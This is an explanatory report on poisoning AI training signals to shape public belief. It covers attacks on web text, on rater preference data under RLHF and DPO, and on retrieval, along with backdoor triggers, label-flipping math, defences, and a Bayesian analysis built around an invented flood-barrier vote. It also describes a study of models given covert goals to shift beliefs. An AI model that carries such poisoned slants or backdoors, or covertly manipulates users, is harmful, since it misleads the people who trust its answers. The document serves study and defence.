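# Corrupting AI Training Signals to Influence What People Believe

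## How an outsider could reach people's beliefs through an AI system's training

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. Developers train a model by adjusting its numerical settings until its output fits a training signal, which can be text to predict, ratings of its answers, or a score that a computer calculates. Much of that signal comes from people who do not work for the developer, such as those who write web pages, rate answers for pay, or press a thumbs-up button during a chat.

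Some of those people may have reasons to poison the data a model learns from, which means placing false or slanted items in it to change the model's behaviour. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, distinguish two goals a poisoner might have. One is to damage the model, for instance so that it answers certain questions with nonsense. The other is to make the model repeat a claim or a recommendation to the people who consult it. The second kind of attack is probably harder to notice, since the model can otherwise go on working normally.

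### The stages of training, and who can touch them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a chatbot, from data collection to updates after release. Different outsiders can influence the chatbot at each stage.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of mostly web text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, both put the text at more than ten trillion tokens. Both companies draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on pages that their own crawlers collect. Anyone who can get text onto a public page, even as a comment under somebody else's article, could try to influence the model at this stage. But they can't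 control which pages a crawler visits, and the companies filter what they gather. The delay between collection and release can be only a few months. OpenAI's crawler was still collecting pages for GPT-6 Astra in about May 2026, and the model reached the EU market on 3 September.

A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably behave like an assistant until later stages, called post-training, turn it into one. Developers begin post-training by tuning the model on example answers written by people or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The human writers include contractors and data vendors' staff, so an attacker would have to get hired to join them. Each example probably influences the model more than a web page does, because there are far fewer examples. Examples written by models offer a less obvious route. OpenAI used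 GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the data for GPT-6 Astra. A falsehood in an older model could in principle pass into a newer one through such data, but this is a guess based on how the pipeline works, not a documented event.

Developers then tune the model on feedback. Anthropic explains in its notice on model training that the model writes several answers to a prompt and human reviewers judge them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Training then makes the better-rated kind of answer more likely. This is generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers often record which answers people preferred and train a second model on these records, known as preference data. This reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and it can score far more answers than people could read. A mistake in the preference data can therefore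 spread well beyond the answers people rated.

Two groups of outsiders supply the ratings. Paid raters judge material that the company gives them, while ordinary users choose their own questions. Anthropic mentions crowd workers among its sources, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions human trainers. Anthropic may also train on chats that users send in through its thumbs-up, thumbs-down and feedback buttons. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra covers interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, unless users have opted out. It does not mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

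A user is still in a weak position to corrupt training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the user picks the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. The attacker therefore has to get the model to state the falsehood before rewarding it. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and compute the score, so raters have no influence on it. Programs can rarely do this for questions about politics or history.

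Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. Many products use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages, documents or stored memories while composing an answer. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged, so strictly speaking it is not training. But the owner of a fetched page can influence an answer without waiting for a training run, and the user may see much the same confident paragraph either way. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Russian-language answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of cases, compared with 4.0% for Latvian-language answers. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to retrieval. A chatbot repeating propaganda is therefore weak evidence that anyone has poisoned its training.

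NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attackers by what they control:

| Kind of access | What the attacker can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or alter items that a model learns from | Web authors, paid raters, users whose ratings the developer trains on |
| Resource control | Alter pages or documents that a model fetches while answering | Owners and editors of those pages |
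| Query access | Send prompts to the model | Any user |
| Model control | Alter the model's own parameters | Someone who publishes a doctored model for others to build on |

One person can have several of these kinds of access. A crawler may collect a website owner's page for training data, and the AI system may later fetch the same page to answer a question. A user who can at first only query the system gains a little control over its training data once the developer trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

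Access that takes so few resources attracts very different groups. States are the obvious suspects, and the best-known case is the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites. Companies could gain from a model that favours their products. The access also attracts activists who dislike AI firms' use of web text. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to poisoning, with 46,000 followers, and reports that false posts once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries normally draw on fetched pages, so the posts probably reached the summary through retrieval and may not have changed any model.

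### Four links from signal to belief

Suppose that Eastmere, an invented coastal town, is about to vote on a flood barrier. An opponent wants voters to believe that a barrier of the same design collapsed abroad in 2019. No such collapse happened. For the opponent to succeed by way of a chatbot's training, four things have to go right:

1. The attacker gets material into the training signal.
2. The material survives filtering and changes the model.
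3. The changed model gives the false claim to people who did not ask for it.
4. Those people believe it.

Getting the material into the training data mostly takes labour. The opponent might post the story of the collapse in comment sections across the web. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them, a small share of a very large archive.

Most of the effort then goes to waste. When the researchers simulated the next steps, 71.9% of inserted comments came through the software that strips a page down to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends in the training text:

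0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 130 pages for every 100,000 the opponent tries. The estimate comes from inserting comments into archived pages, not live ones, and from one openly published set of filters, so the rate for a commercial developer could be quite different.

For the second link to hold, the claim must enter the data, and the model must learn it and keep it. A hundred or so pages are a tiny fraction of ten trillion tokens. But hardly anyone has written about this barrier, which helps the opponent. Researchers call such a subject a data void, meaning so little reliable text exists about it that whoever writes about it dominates. By contrast, a false claim about the Second World War would have to compete with libraries of existing text. Post-training may undo some of the damage. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted text, and later tuning on clean examples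 removed much of the effect, especially in the larger of those models.

The opponent could instead target the ratings, by getting the chatbot to produce the story in private chats and rating it as a good answer. Filtering would then depend on whether the developer trains on those ratings at all, and how much one account counts among all the others.

Now a voter who has never heard of the opponent asks the chatbot whether the design is safe, and the answer mentions the 2019 collapse. The words "did not ask for it" in the third link matter because many poisoning experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. If no normal person would type the trigger, the attacker has shown that the model can be corrupted but has misled nobody. The Eastmere claim has to appear in reply to an ordinary question. It also has to appear even when the chatbot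 searches the web before answering, which may turn up the engineers' own account and lead the chatbot to leave the claim out.

Graf and colleagues trace a similar path, but only from the injected comment to the point where its content reappears in a user's chat. The voter in Eastmere may not believe in the collapse if they know something about engineering, distrust chatbots, or look it up and find nothing. A voter who does believe it may still vote for the barrier because the town floods every winter. Believing a claim and changing one's mind about a policy are different outcomes, and an experiment can find one without the other.

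The attack fails if any step fails. But an attacker only needs to change a model once to reach everyone who asks it a question the change affects, while someone distributing leaflets has to deliver them to each household.

### Cases that look similar

This threat is different from an AI company's power over its own product, though people often confuse the two. A developer chooses which reward signals to use and how much weight each gets, and can steer the finished model with a system prompt, instructions the model receives before the user's first message. If the company slants the model's answers on purpose, no outsider has corrupted anything. But users cannot tell from the chat where a slant came from, so deliberately slanted models are useful for studying how slanted answers affect people's beliefs.

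*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such studies, run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants stated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with a model that had a covert goal, while a control group read information cards. Everyone then stated a final position. The model was able to shift both beliefs and behaviour, but it had a whole conversation in which to persuade people. A poisoned model might insert one false sentence into an otherwise fair answer, which could well have a smaller effect.

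Some propagandists use AI only as a writing tool, without changing anyone else's model. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, shows that small models on ordinary hardware can produce political messages in the voice of an invented persona, with no human in the loop. Those messages address people directly, but they still bear on the first link because they show how easy the raw material has become to produce. Text written for human readers can also end up in a web crawl, even if its author didn't have language models in mind.

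In the third case, nobody is trying to corrupt the model. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so honest ratings can teach a model to flatter. This probably happened when OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals for a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Such episodes are evidence that ratings from ordinary users can change a model that the public relies on. They are weaker evidence about what an attacker could do, because the honest users all favored agreeable answers in general, while the attacker considered here is one person pushing one claim.

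### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the more benign kind, the speaker is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the listener room to weigh them. Manipulation is the kind that bypasses or undermines the listener's reasoning, whether by exploiting a bias or by misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives examples from everyday life, including guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail, and gaslighting, where one person makes another doubt their own judgement.

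The Eastmere claim fits these definitions a little awkwardly, because the attack as a whole is manipulation but its last step looks like ordinary information. The chatbot's answer is calm, contains no guilt trip, and offers what looks like a relevant fact. A voter who turns against the barrier after hearing it is reasoning quite well from bad evidence. The model needs no goal of its own, since the opponent, whom the voter never sees, does all the deliberate misleading.

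A researcher who scans a chatbot's answers for manipulative wording would therefore miss the Eastmere claim. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict how much the model changed people's minds. They count any shift in belief or behaviour as a success, whether or not it was achieved fairly.

### Which evidence bears on which link

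No study has followed a corrupted signal through to a changed belief. The existing evidence covers separate steps and comes from different systems. Graf and colleagues planted text in models of at most 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a full-scale commercial model, acting on instructions. Multiplying a success rate from the first study by an effect on beliefs from the second would give a number with little meaning.

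| Kind of evidence | Links it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How far bad feedback can move a model; how a listener should treat a source that may be corrupt | Whether real systems and real people meet the assumptions |
| Experiments on models | Entry into the data, change in the model, false answers to ordinary questions | Whether the result carries over to commercial training, and whether anyone would believe the answers |
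| Audits of public chatbots | False answers to ordinary questions | Whether poisoning, retrieval or plain error caused them |
| Case reports | Attempts to get material in, and sometimes a visible change in a product | How often attempts fail unseen, and what users came to believe |
| Experiments and field studies on people | Belief | Whether an outsider could have produced the same slant through training |

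## What theory says about corrupted feedback and trusting listeners

Most of the theory on this threat concerns two of the four links, how the model changes and what the listener believes. Because it simplifies both learners and listeners, it is better for identifying what makes an attack easy than for predicting how much effort one would take.

### From votes to rewards

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

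P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as likely as possible. For a single pair of answers, this makes A's lead equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's.

In the Eastmere flood barrier example, answer A says that no barrier of this design has collapsed, and answer B mentions the invented collapse of 2019. If 80 honest raters prefer A and 20 prefer B, A's lead is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The opponent can erase it by adding 60 false votes for B, which makes the count 80 to 80. If only five people rated the pair and they split 4 to 1, A's lead is the same, but three false votes erase it. A paid rater who can change existing votes needs about half as many, because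 each change moves a vote from A to B. That rater needs 30 changes in the first case and two in the second, where B ends up ahead 3 to 2.

So an attack takes less effort when fewer honest people have rated the subject, and a developer with millions of ratings may have almost none about a barrier in a small town. The example treats each pair of answers separately, but a real reward model is a neural network, and what it learns about one subject affects how it scores others. Honest ratings of other engineering answers might therefore keep A's score from falling. The same effect can help an attacker, as some of the theorems below show.

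### From rewards to answers

The developer next tunes the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If nothing held it back, the chatbot could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the chatbot as it stood before this stage. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a number β sets how heavily the distance counts. The goal is to maximise

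average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π gives the chatbot's probabilities for each answer and π_ref gives the reference model's. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call the distribution on the right π*, the goal equals β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The choice of π doesn't affect the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the chatbot does best by matching π* exactly, which makes the second term zero.

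The exponential can turn a small error in the reward into a large change in how often the chatbot gives an answer. Suppose a correctly trained chatbot would give the collapse story 0.1% of the time, and false votes have raised that answer's score by 0.5. With β at 0.1, the odds of the answer are multiplied by e^5, or about 148. Odds of 1 to 999 become 148 to 999, a probability of about 13%. With β at 0.5, the same error would raise the probability to only 0.27%.

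In the Bradley–Terry formula, an error of 0.5 is only the difference between raters who split evenly and raters who split 62 to 38. If ten honest raters had split five to five on the collapse story, three false votes would make it eight to five and raise its score by about 0.47. With β at 0.1, if that whole shift went to the false answer, its probability would rise from 0.1% to about 10%.

A good reply to this is that training never reinforces an answer the model never produces. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by assuming that the reference model gives every possible answer some probability. But real training can only use the answers the chatbot happens to write. An answer with a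 probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 attempts, and its inflated score has no effect until it appears.

The reply is strongest for invented facts like the Eastmere collapse, which an ordinary model would have no reason to mention. It is weaker for a slant that the model already shows now and then, such as dwelling on the barrier's cost. It is also weaker against DPO, which skips the reward model and trains directly on recorded pairs, so the false answer only has to be in the file, whether or not the model being trained would have written it. An attacker could also plant the story in web text first, so that the pretrained model occasionally repeats it, and then use ratings to amplify it.

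### Learners that stop looking for honest evidence

The attacks in the literature that need the least tampering are on bandit algorithms, which are much simpler than chatbots. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, such as news articles to put on a front page, and learns from the reward each choice brings, such as a click. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who can see each reward and lower it before it reaches the algorithm. The attacker wants the algorithm to settle on a poor option.

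An attacker who alters rewards can steer two popular bandit algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB, toward a target option, and the total tampering required provably grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from ten thousand rounds to a hundred million would only double it. The attacker lowers the rewards for every option except the target. A good bandit algorithm soon stops choosing options that look bad, so the attacker rarely needs to alter a reward after that. In one simulation with two options, the algorithm chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with six rounds without the attack.

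Inflating the target's rewards requires far more tampering than lowering the rewards of the alternatives, because the attacker has to alter the feedback every time the algorithm picks the target.

Later work strengthened the result. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) gives an attack whose total change to the rewards grows with only the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and proves that no attacker can do much better. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), Ma and Zhou showed that every "no-regret" algorithm, meaning any algorithm whose average reward approaches that of the best single option, can also be attacked. The total change still shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the number of rounds.

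Jun and colleagues' attacker is implausibly powerful, since hardly anyone outside a company can intercept every reward and change it by any amount. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes both powers. Its attacker is like a restaurant owner who cannot alter real customers' reviews but can use fake accounts to post reviews within the normal range of stars. The attacker waits until each rival has some ratings, then adds enough of the lowest ratings to bring the rival's average below a cautious estimate of the target's. Zeng and colleagues proved that, with high probability, UCB will then not choose that rival for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the rival's number of ratings. The attack does not work if the target's own average is already close to one star, because no permitted rating can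 push the rivals far enough below it.

How far this applies to chatbots depends on how the developer collects feedback. The attack requires little corrupted feedback because the misled algorithm stops gathering the evidence that would correct it. Repeatedly retraining a chatbot on ratings of its own recent answers might create a milder version of this loop, since users cannot rate an answer that the chatbot no longer gives. There is no such loop if the developer trains once on a fixed file of ratings, because the honest votes stay in the file.

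### Outvoting or altering a fixed file

Training on a fixed file is called offline RLHF, and an attacker can corrupt the file by adding comparisons or relabeling existing ones. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied the first method in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They found that the number of added comparisons sufficient to steer the model to a target of the attacker's choosing grows in proportion to the number of honest comparisons already in the file. The Eastmere votes follow the same pattern, since 60 false votes against 100 honest ones is the same ratio as three against five. In pretraining experiments, by contrast, a near-constant number of planted documents can be enough regardless of the dataset's size.

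The bounds that grow with the file are upper bounds. They show that a given number of fakes is enough, but not that fewer would fail, so they don't show that larger files are safer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) goes further when it describes the result as showing that an attacker "needs" numerous poisoned pairs. Nika and colleagues did derive a lower bound for DPO, but their formula subtracts the number of honest comparisons, so for a large file the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. Their construction also depends on how strongly the honest data pull against the target, and if those data already favour it, the attacker need not add anything.

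Their attacker is again strong, with full knowledge of the learning problem and the ability to write a pair of answers that differ in any way the attack requires. Real attackers would have to use cruder pairs. The comparison between methods is still useful. The further the attacker's target is from the reference model, the better DPO seems to resist relative to RLHF.

Yang, Xu and Lai analysed the second method, in which the attacker flips labels and adds nothing. They assume a "log-linear" model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and turns the scores into probabilities. They found that flipping a given label in this model always shifts the training update by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the model has learned so far. Suppose the model gives the original preference a probability p. The honest label pushes the model towards that preference in proportion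 to 1 − p, and the flipped label pushes it away in proportion to p. Flipping the label therefore changes the push in proportion to (1 − p) + p, which is 1 for any value of p.

Flipping a comparison in the file gives one fixed push, and the attacker looks for the smallest set of pushes that adds up to the shift they want. No single push can be longer than 2β, so the number of flips must be at least the length of the required shift divided by 2β. If β is 0.1 and the required shift has length 40, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, and sometimes no set works. When the available pushes are weak and point in many different directions, the researchers can prove that no attack with a given number of flips will succeed.

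The researchers also tried the attack on 50 comparisons from a public dataset of Reddit users' preferences. Two search methods found the right seven labels to flip, and the model retrained on the flipped data ended up about 19 times further from the honestly trained model than from the attacker's target. But the researchers had built the test around seven flips they knew would work. The result therefore shows that an attacker can find a solution where one exists, but it gives little evidence of how often one exists.

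Kusaka and colleagues explain how an attacker might need to flip fewer preference labels. Suppose a file holds a million labelled comparisons, and the final layer of the reward model uses four thousand features. Training uses only the labels' combined effect on those features, so many different sets of flips produce exactly the same reward model, and the attacker can choose the smallest set. An attacker might therefore move the score of one answer partly by mislabelling others that share its features, including answers on subjects nobody is watching. The researchers' analysis assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled file, which few paid raters could do, and can make fractional changes to the labels.

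An attacker without such knowledge may still do well on a point nobody else cares about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, under two published methods for combining the preferences of raters who disagree, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. In the example behind one of the proofs, a rater gains influence over the whole outcome by exaggerating a preference about a feature that is irrelevant to everyone. The proof covers only the worst case for specific methods, but like the five-vote example, it suggests that an attacker gains most where honest raters provide little or no signal.

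Some of these attacks also work in experiments. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels in several real and simulated datasets. In their most extreme case, which used safety ratings for a 7-billion-parameter language model, changing 0.3% of the data was enough to make the reward model favour the attacker's chosen answers nearly every time. In other cases they often needed to change between 1% and 10%. They also note that screening preference data is difficult because an odd preference may simply reflect the rater's taste, whereas a developer can check whether a picture labelled "cat" shows a cat.

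### What a robust training method guarantees

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by the same three researchers who designed the label-flip attack, proposes a defence. How strongly a flipped label can push the model depends only on how different the two answers are, so a developer can calculate this strength before training without knowing which labels are false. The simplest version of the defence ranks all comparisons by strength and discards the top K, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

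The researchers proved that a model trained this way stays within a calculable distance of the model that clean data would have produced, whichever labels the attacker chose. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The attacker only flips labels. Adding comparisons or rewriting answers falls outside it.
- The model is log-linear, unlike a modern chatbot.
- Training stays within a limited region around the reference model.
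- K is at least as large as the true number of flips.

The last condition is awkward in practice because the developer loses the guarantee if they set K too low and throws away good data if they set it too high.

In tests on 160,000 comparisons, the researchers flipped 48,000 (30%), which they describe as a stress test rather than an estimate of what real attackers do. When the flips fell on the strongest comparisons, discarding those comparisons cut the model's distance from the clean one from 0.155 to 0.018. The gain was much smaller against flips chosen to reach a specific target, at 9.3% over a control that had the same penalty for drifting but kept all the data. With smaller attacks, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. That is bad news for the Eastmere voter, because an attacker pushing a single false claim would probably flip far fewer than 30% of the labels. The distance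 also covers many prompts at once, so it could be low even if the model changed a lot on one of them.

Other defences need similar advance knowledge. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study a learner that requests comparisons as it learns, and an attacker who intercepts them. The attacker leaves alone any comparison involving the behaviour the attacker wants, and answers the others as if the behaviour in them were worthless. Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove that this teaches the learner the attacker's chosen behaviour. In a simulated grid world, the attack made an agent move down when it should have moved right.

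Their defence repeats the same comparison many times and adjusts the average answer upwards, by an amount that depends on the maximum number of answers an attacker could have changed. In a simulation, the agent using this defence chose the right action 97.72% of the time, the same as with no attacker. However, the stated settings imply about eight trillion answers per comparison, of which the attacker could change about five million. No company could collect that many human ratings. The researchers also accept that nothing can protect a learner if the attacker can change every answer.

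Repetition is not always possible. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the learner gets only one label for each attempt, so it cannot collect repeated labels and compare them. It must also assume an upper limit on the number of false labels. A developer who doesn't know how many raters are dishonest could choose a cautious limit, but none of these proofs establishes what it should be.

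Even a perfect defence of this kind would only recover what the model would have learned from honest raters, including any preference they have for flattery.

### How far to believe a source that may be captured

Suppose the chatbot falsely tells a voter in Eastmere that a barrier like theirs collapsed in 2019. How much should the voter believe it?

Bayes' rule gives an answer once the voter has put numbers on three things. Say the voter starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that such a collapse happened. They also think that the chatbot would mention a real collapse 90% of the time, and would mention one that never happened 10% of the time. After the chatbot mentions it, the voter should believe it with a probability of

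(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

Now suppose the voter allows a 30% chance that somebody has captured the chatbot on this subject, so that it would mention the collapse whether or not it happened. The chance of hearing the claim if it is true becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, and if it is false, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Belief rises only to

(0.2 × 0.93) / (0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.37) = 0.186 / 0.482 ≈ 39%

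Most of the fall comes from the false case. Suspicion barely changes how likely the voter is to hear the claim if it is true, but makes them almost four times as likely to hear it if it is false. Even mild suspicion therefore has a noticeable effect:

| Chance that the source is captured | Belief after hearing the claim |
|---|---|
| 0% | 69% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 50% | 30% |
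| 100% | 20% |

Suspecting that the chatbot has been captured should change a voter's belief only when the chatbot reports a collapse. If it doesn't mention one, belief in a collapse should drop to about 3% whether or not the voter suspects capture, because a chatbot captured on this point would have reported a collapse.

All this assumes that voters can estimate the probability of capture. Real users have little basis for an estimate, since a planted claim looks the same as an honest one. They may also not reason this way at all, and only experiments on people can settle whether they do.

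### What secrecy buys, and what distrust costs

The best-known theory of how a self-interested source can influence a rational listener is Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their main example, a prosecutor who always wants a conviction chooses how to investigate. The judge knows how the investigation works and sees the result. If the judge starts with a 30% belief in guilt and convicts at 50%, the prosecutor can win 60% of cases. The best investigation for the prosecutor always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent, which leaves the judge's belief at exactly 50% after each incriminating result.

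So openness limits persuasion but does not prevent it. A listener who knows how the source behaves can be swayed in individual cases, but their beliefs must average out to where they started. In the Eastmere example, a voter will oppose the barrier if they think a collapse is at least 50% likely. An openly biased source could report every real collapse and also claim a collapse in a quarter of the cases where none happened. The voter would then hear the claim 40% of the time, and each time would think a collapse exactly 50% likely. No source that is open about its bias can get the voter to oppose the barrier more often than that.

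A hidden attacker can ignore the limit and make the chatbot assert the claim every time. A voter who trusts the chatbot then gives the claim a 69% probability. If the voter knew about the capture, the same words would leave that probability at 20%, so in this example secrecy raises the voter's belief by 49 percentage points. This may be why an attacker would take the trouble to corrupt a chatbot instead of publishing the claim under their own name. The attacker exploits the trust that the chatbot earned by being right about other things.

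Voters could protect themselves by distrusting chatbots in general, but they would also lose the benefit of honest ones. Suppose a voter only wants to be right about whether the collapse happened. A voter who follows the chatbot is right 90% of the time if it is honest, but only 20% of the time if it has been captured. A voter who ignores it and always assumes there was no collapse is right 80% of the time. The two policies do equally well when the chance of capture is one in seven, or about 14%. Below that, the voter does better to follow the chatbot, even knowing that it will sometimes mislead them.

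The break-even point applies to a single subject, and the risk surely varies between subjects. Hardly anyone stands to gain from corrupting an answer about boiling eggs, so a sensible listener would keep most of their suspicion for questions about things like a local vote, a product recommendation or a war. An attacker who only wants to stop people believing something true might welcome distrust spreading everywhere, since it would weaken honest sources as well.

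Asking a second source helps more than general suspicion does, provided the same attacker has not captured both sources. If a second chatbot repeats the claim, and each has its own separate 30% chance of capture, the voter's belief should rise from 39% to 61%. If both chatbots learned from the same planted pages, so that capturing one meant capturing the other, it should rise only to 41%. Chatbots from different companies may not be independent sources, since OpenAI and Anthropic both draw on Common Crawl.

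## Experiments that corrupt the ratings a model learns from

Since 2023, researchers have corrupted real preference data and trained language models on it. In the early experiments, the attacker could edit the file of recorded preferences. In a more recent one, the attacker has only the text box and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that an ordinary user has, and the attack is much weaker. How weak it appears depends on the test, because a model that picks a false statement from a list may never write that statement in an answer.

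### Attackers who can edit the preference data

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot wordier, which would cost its users money because companies commonly charge by the token. They flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset in which raters had marked the safer of two answers. They chose pairs where raters had rejected a much longer answer, and avoided those where a flip would do the most damage to safety.

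The 7-billion-parameter model trained on this data wrote longer answers than a cleanly trained one on 73.10% of prompts. When the researchers instead flipped a random selection of the comparisons that a longer answer had lost, the figure was 57.09%. Random flips also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.41% to 13.65%, compared with 9.90% for the chosen flips, so choosing carefully had more of the intended effect and left fewer signs of the attack. But length is an easy target because almost any two answers differ in length, so an attacker can find thousands of useful comparisons already in the file. Hardly any existing comparisons would mention a subject as specific as a flood barrier in Eastmere.

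In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor, a secret word that makes a model give harmful answers. Their attacker is a paid rater who adds the word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the word from 73% to 42.5%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on other prompts did not fall. The chatbot was much harder to corrupt, and at both 7 and 13 billion parameters it kept refusing harmful requests until the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100.

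Part of the reason is probably that reinforcement learning can reward a harmful answer only after the chatbot writes one. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because honest raters disagree so often. Yang and colleagues note that a preference label affects the final model less directly than a numerical reward would.

A narrower attack needed less data. When all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, 3% of the data was enough, although the backdoor then worked mainly on that subject. This is somewhat worrying for Eastmere, whose opponent cares about only one subject. However, the experiment assumed that the developer checks no labels and uses the same prompts for the reward model and the chatbot.

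Voters would not type a secret word, so these backdoors are of little use for studying how to mislead the public. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that needs no secret word. The aim was to make a model mention a particular name, favourably or unfavourably, in reply to ordinary prompts. The names were Coca Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, Antifa and refugees. The attacker could add new comparisons to a public dataset and supply the text of the answers. The additions came to 3,500 comparisons in a dataset drawn from Reddit (1% of the original number) and 2,000 in one published by Anthropic (4.6%).

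With the Anthropic data, a clean reward model scored an answer with a planted favourable mention above the answer real raters had liked best 30.5% of the time, while the poisoned reward model did so 95.2% of the time. For unfavourable mentions, the figure rose from 13.9% to 80.4%. The researchers then had a chatbot write 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the chatbot on those answers. In most of the experiments, a single round at least doubled how often the chatbot produced the wanted mentions, and further rounds generally added more.

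Of the attacks on a preference file, this one is closest to the Eastmere case because the slant reaches people who did not ask for it. But the planted answers also went into the examples the chatbot trained on before any feedback, which helped the attack because the chatbot had already learned to write them. Keeping those examples separate from the reward model's data weakened the attack. Attempts to detect the planted comparisons failed because they closely resembled the genuine ones.

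### What DPO learns, and what it writes

DPO makes it easier to plant a backdoor than RLHF does, because it trains on the recorded answers themselves. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues embedded harmful backdoors through DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data, about a tenth of what Rando and Tramèr needed with RLHF. In theory, DPO resists better than RLHF when the attacker's target is far from the reference model, but that result concerns a different attacker and compares upper bounds, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this one.

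*PoisonBench* (2024) turned such attacks into a standard test. Unlike *Best-of-Venom*, it separates the effect of the ratings from the effect of the examples, because it poisons only the preference data and leaves the earlier tuning clean. It assumes that a model's owner usually cannot trace where all the preference data came from, since human annotators or other companies' models produced it.

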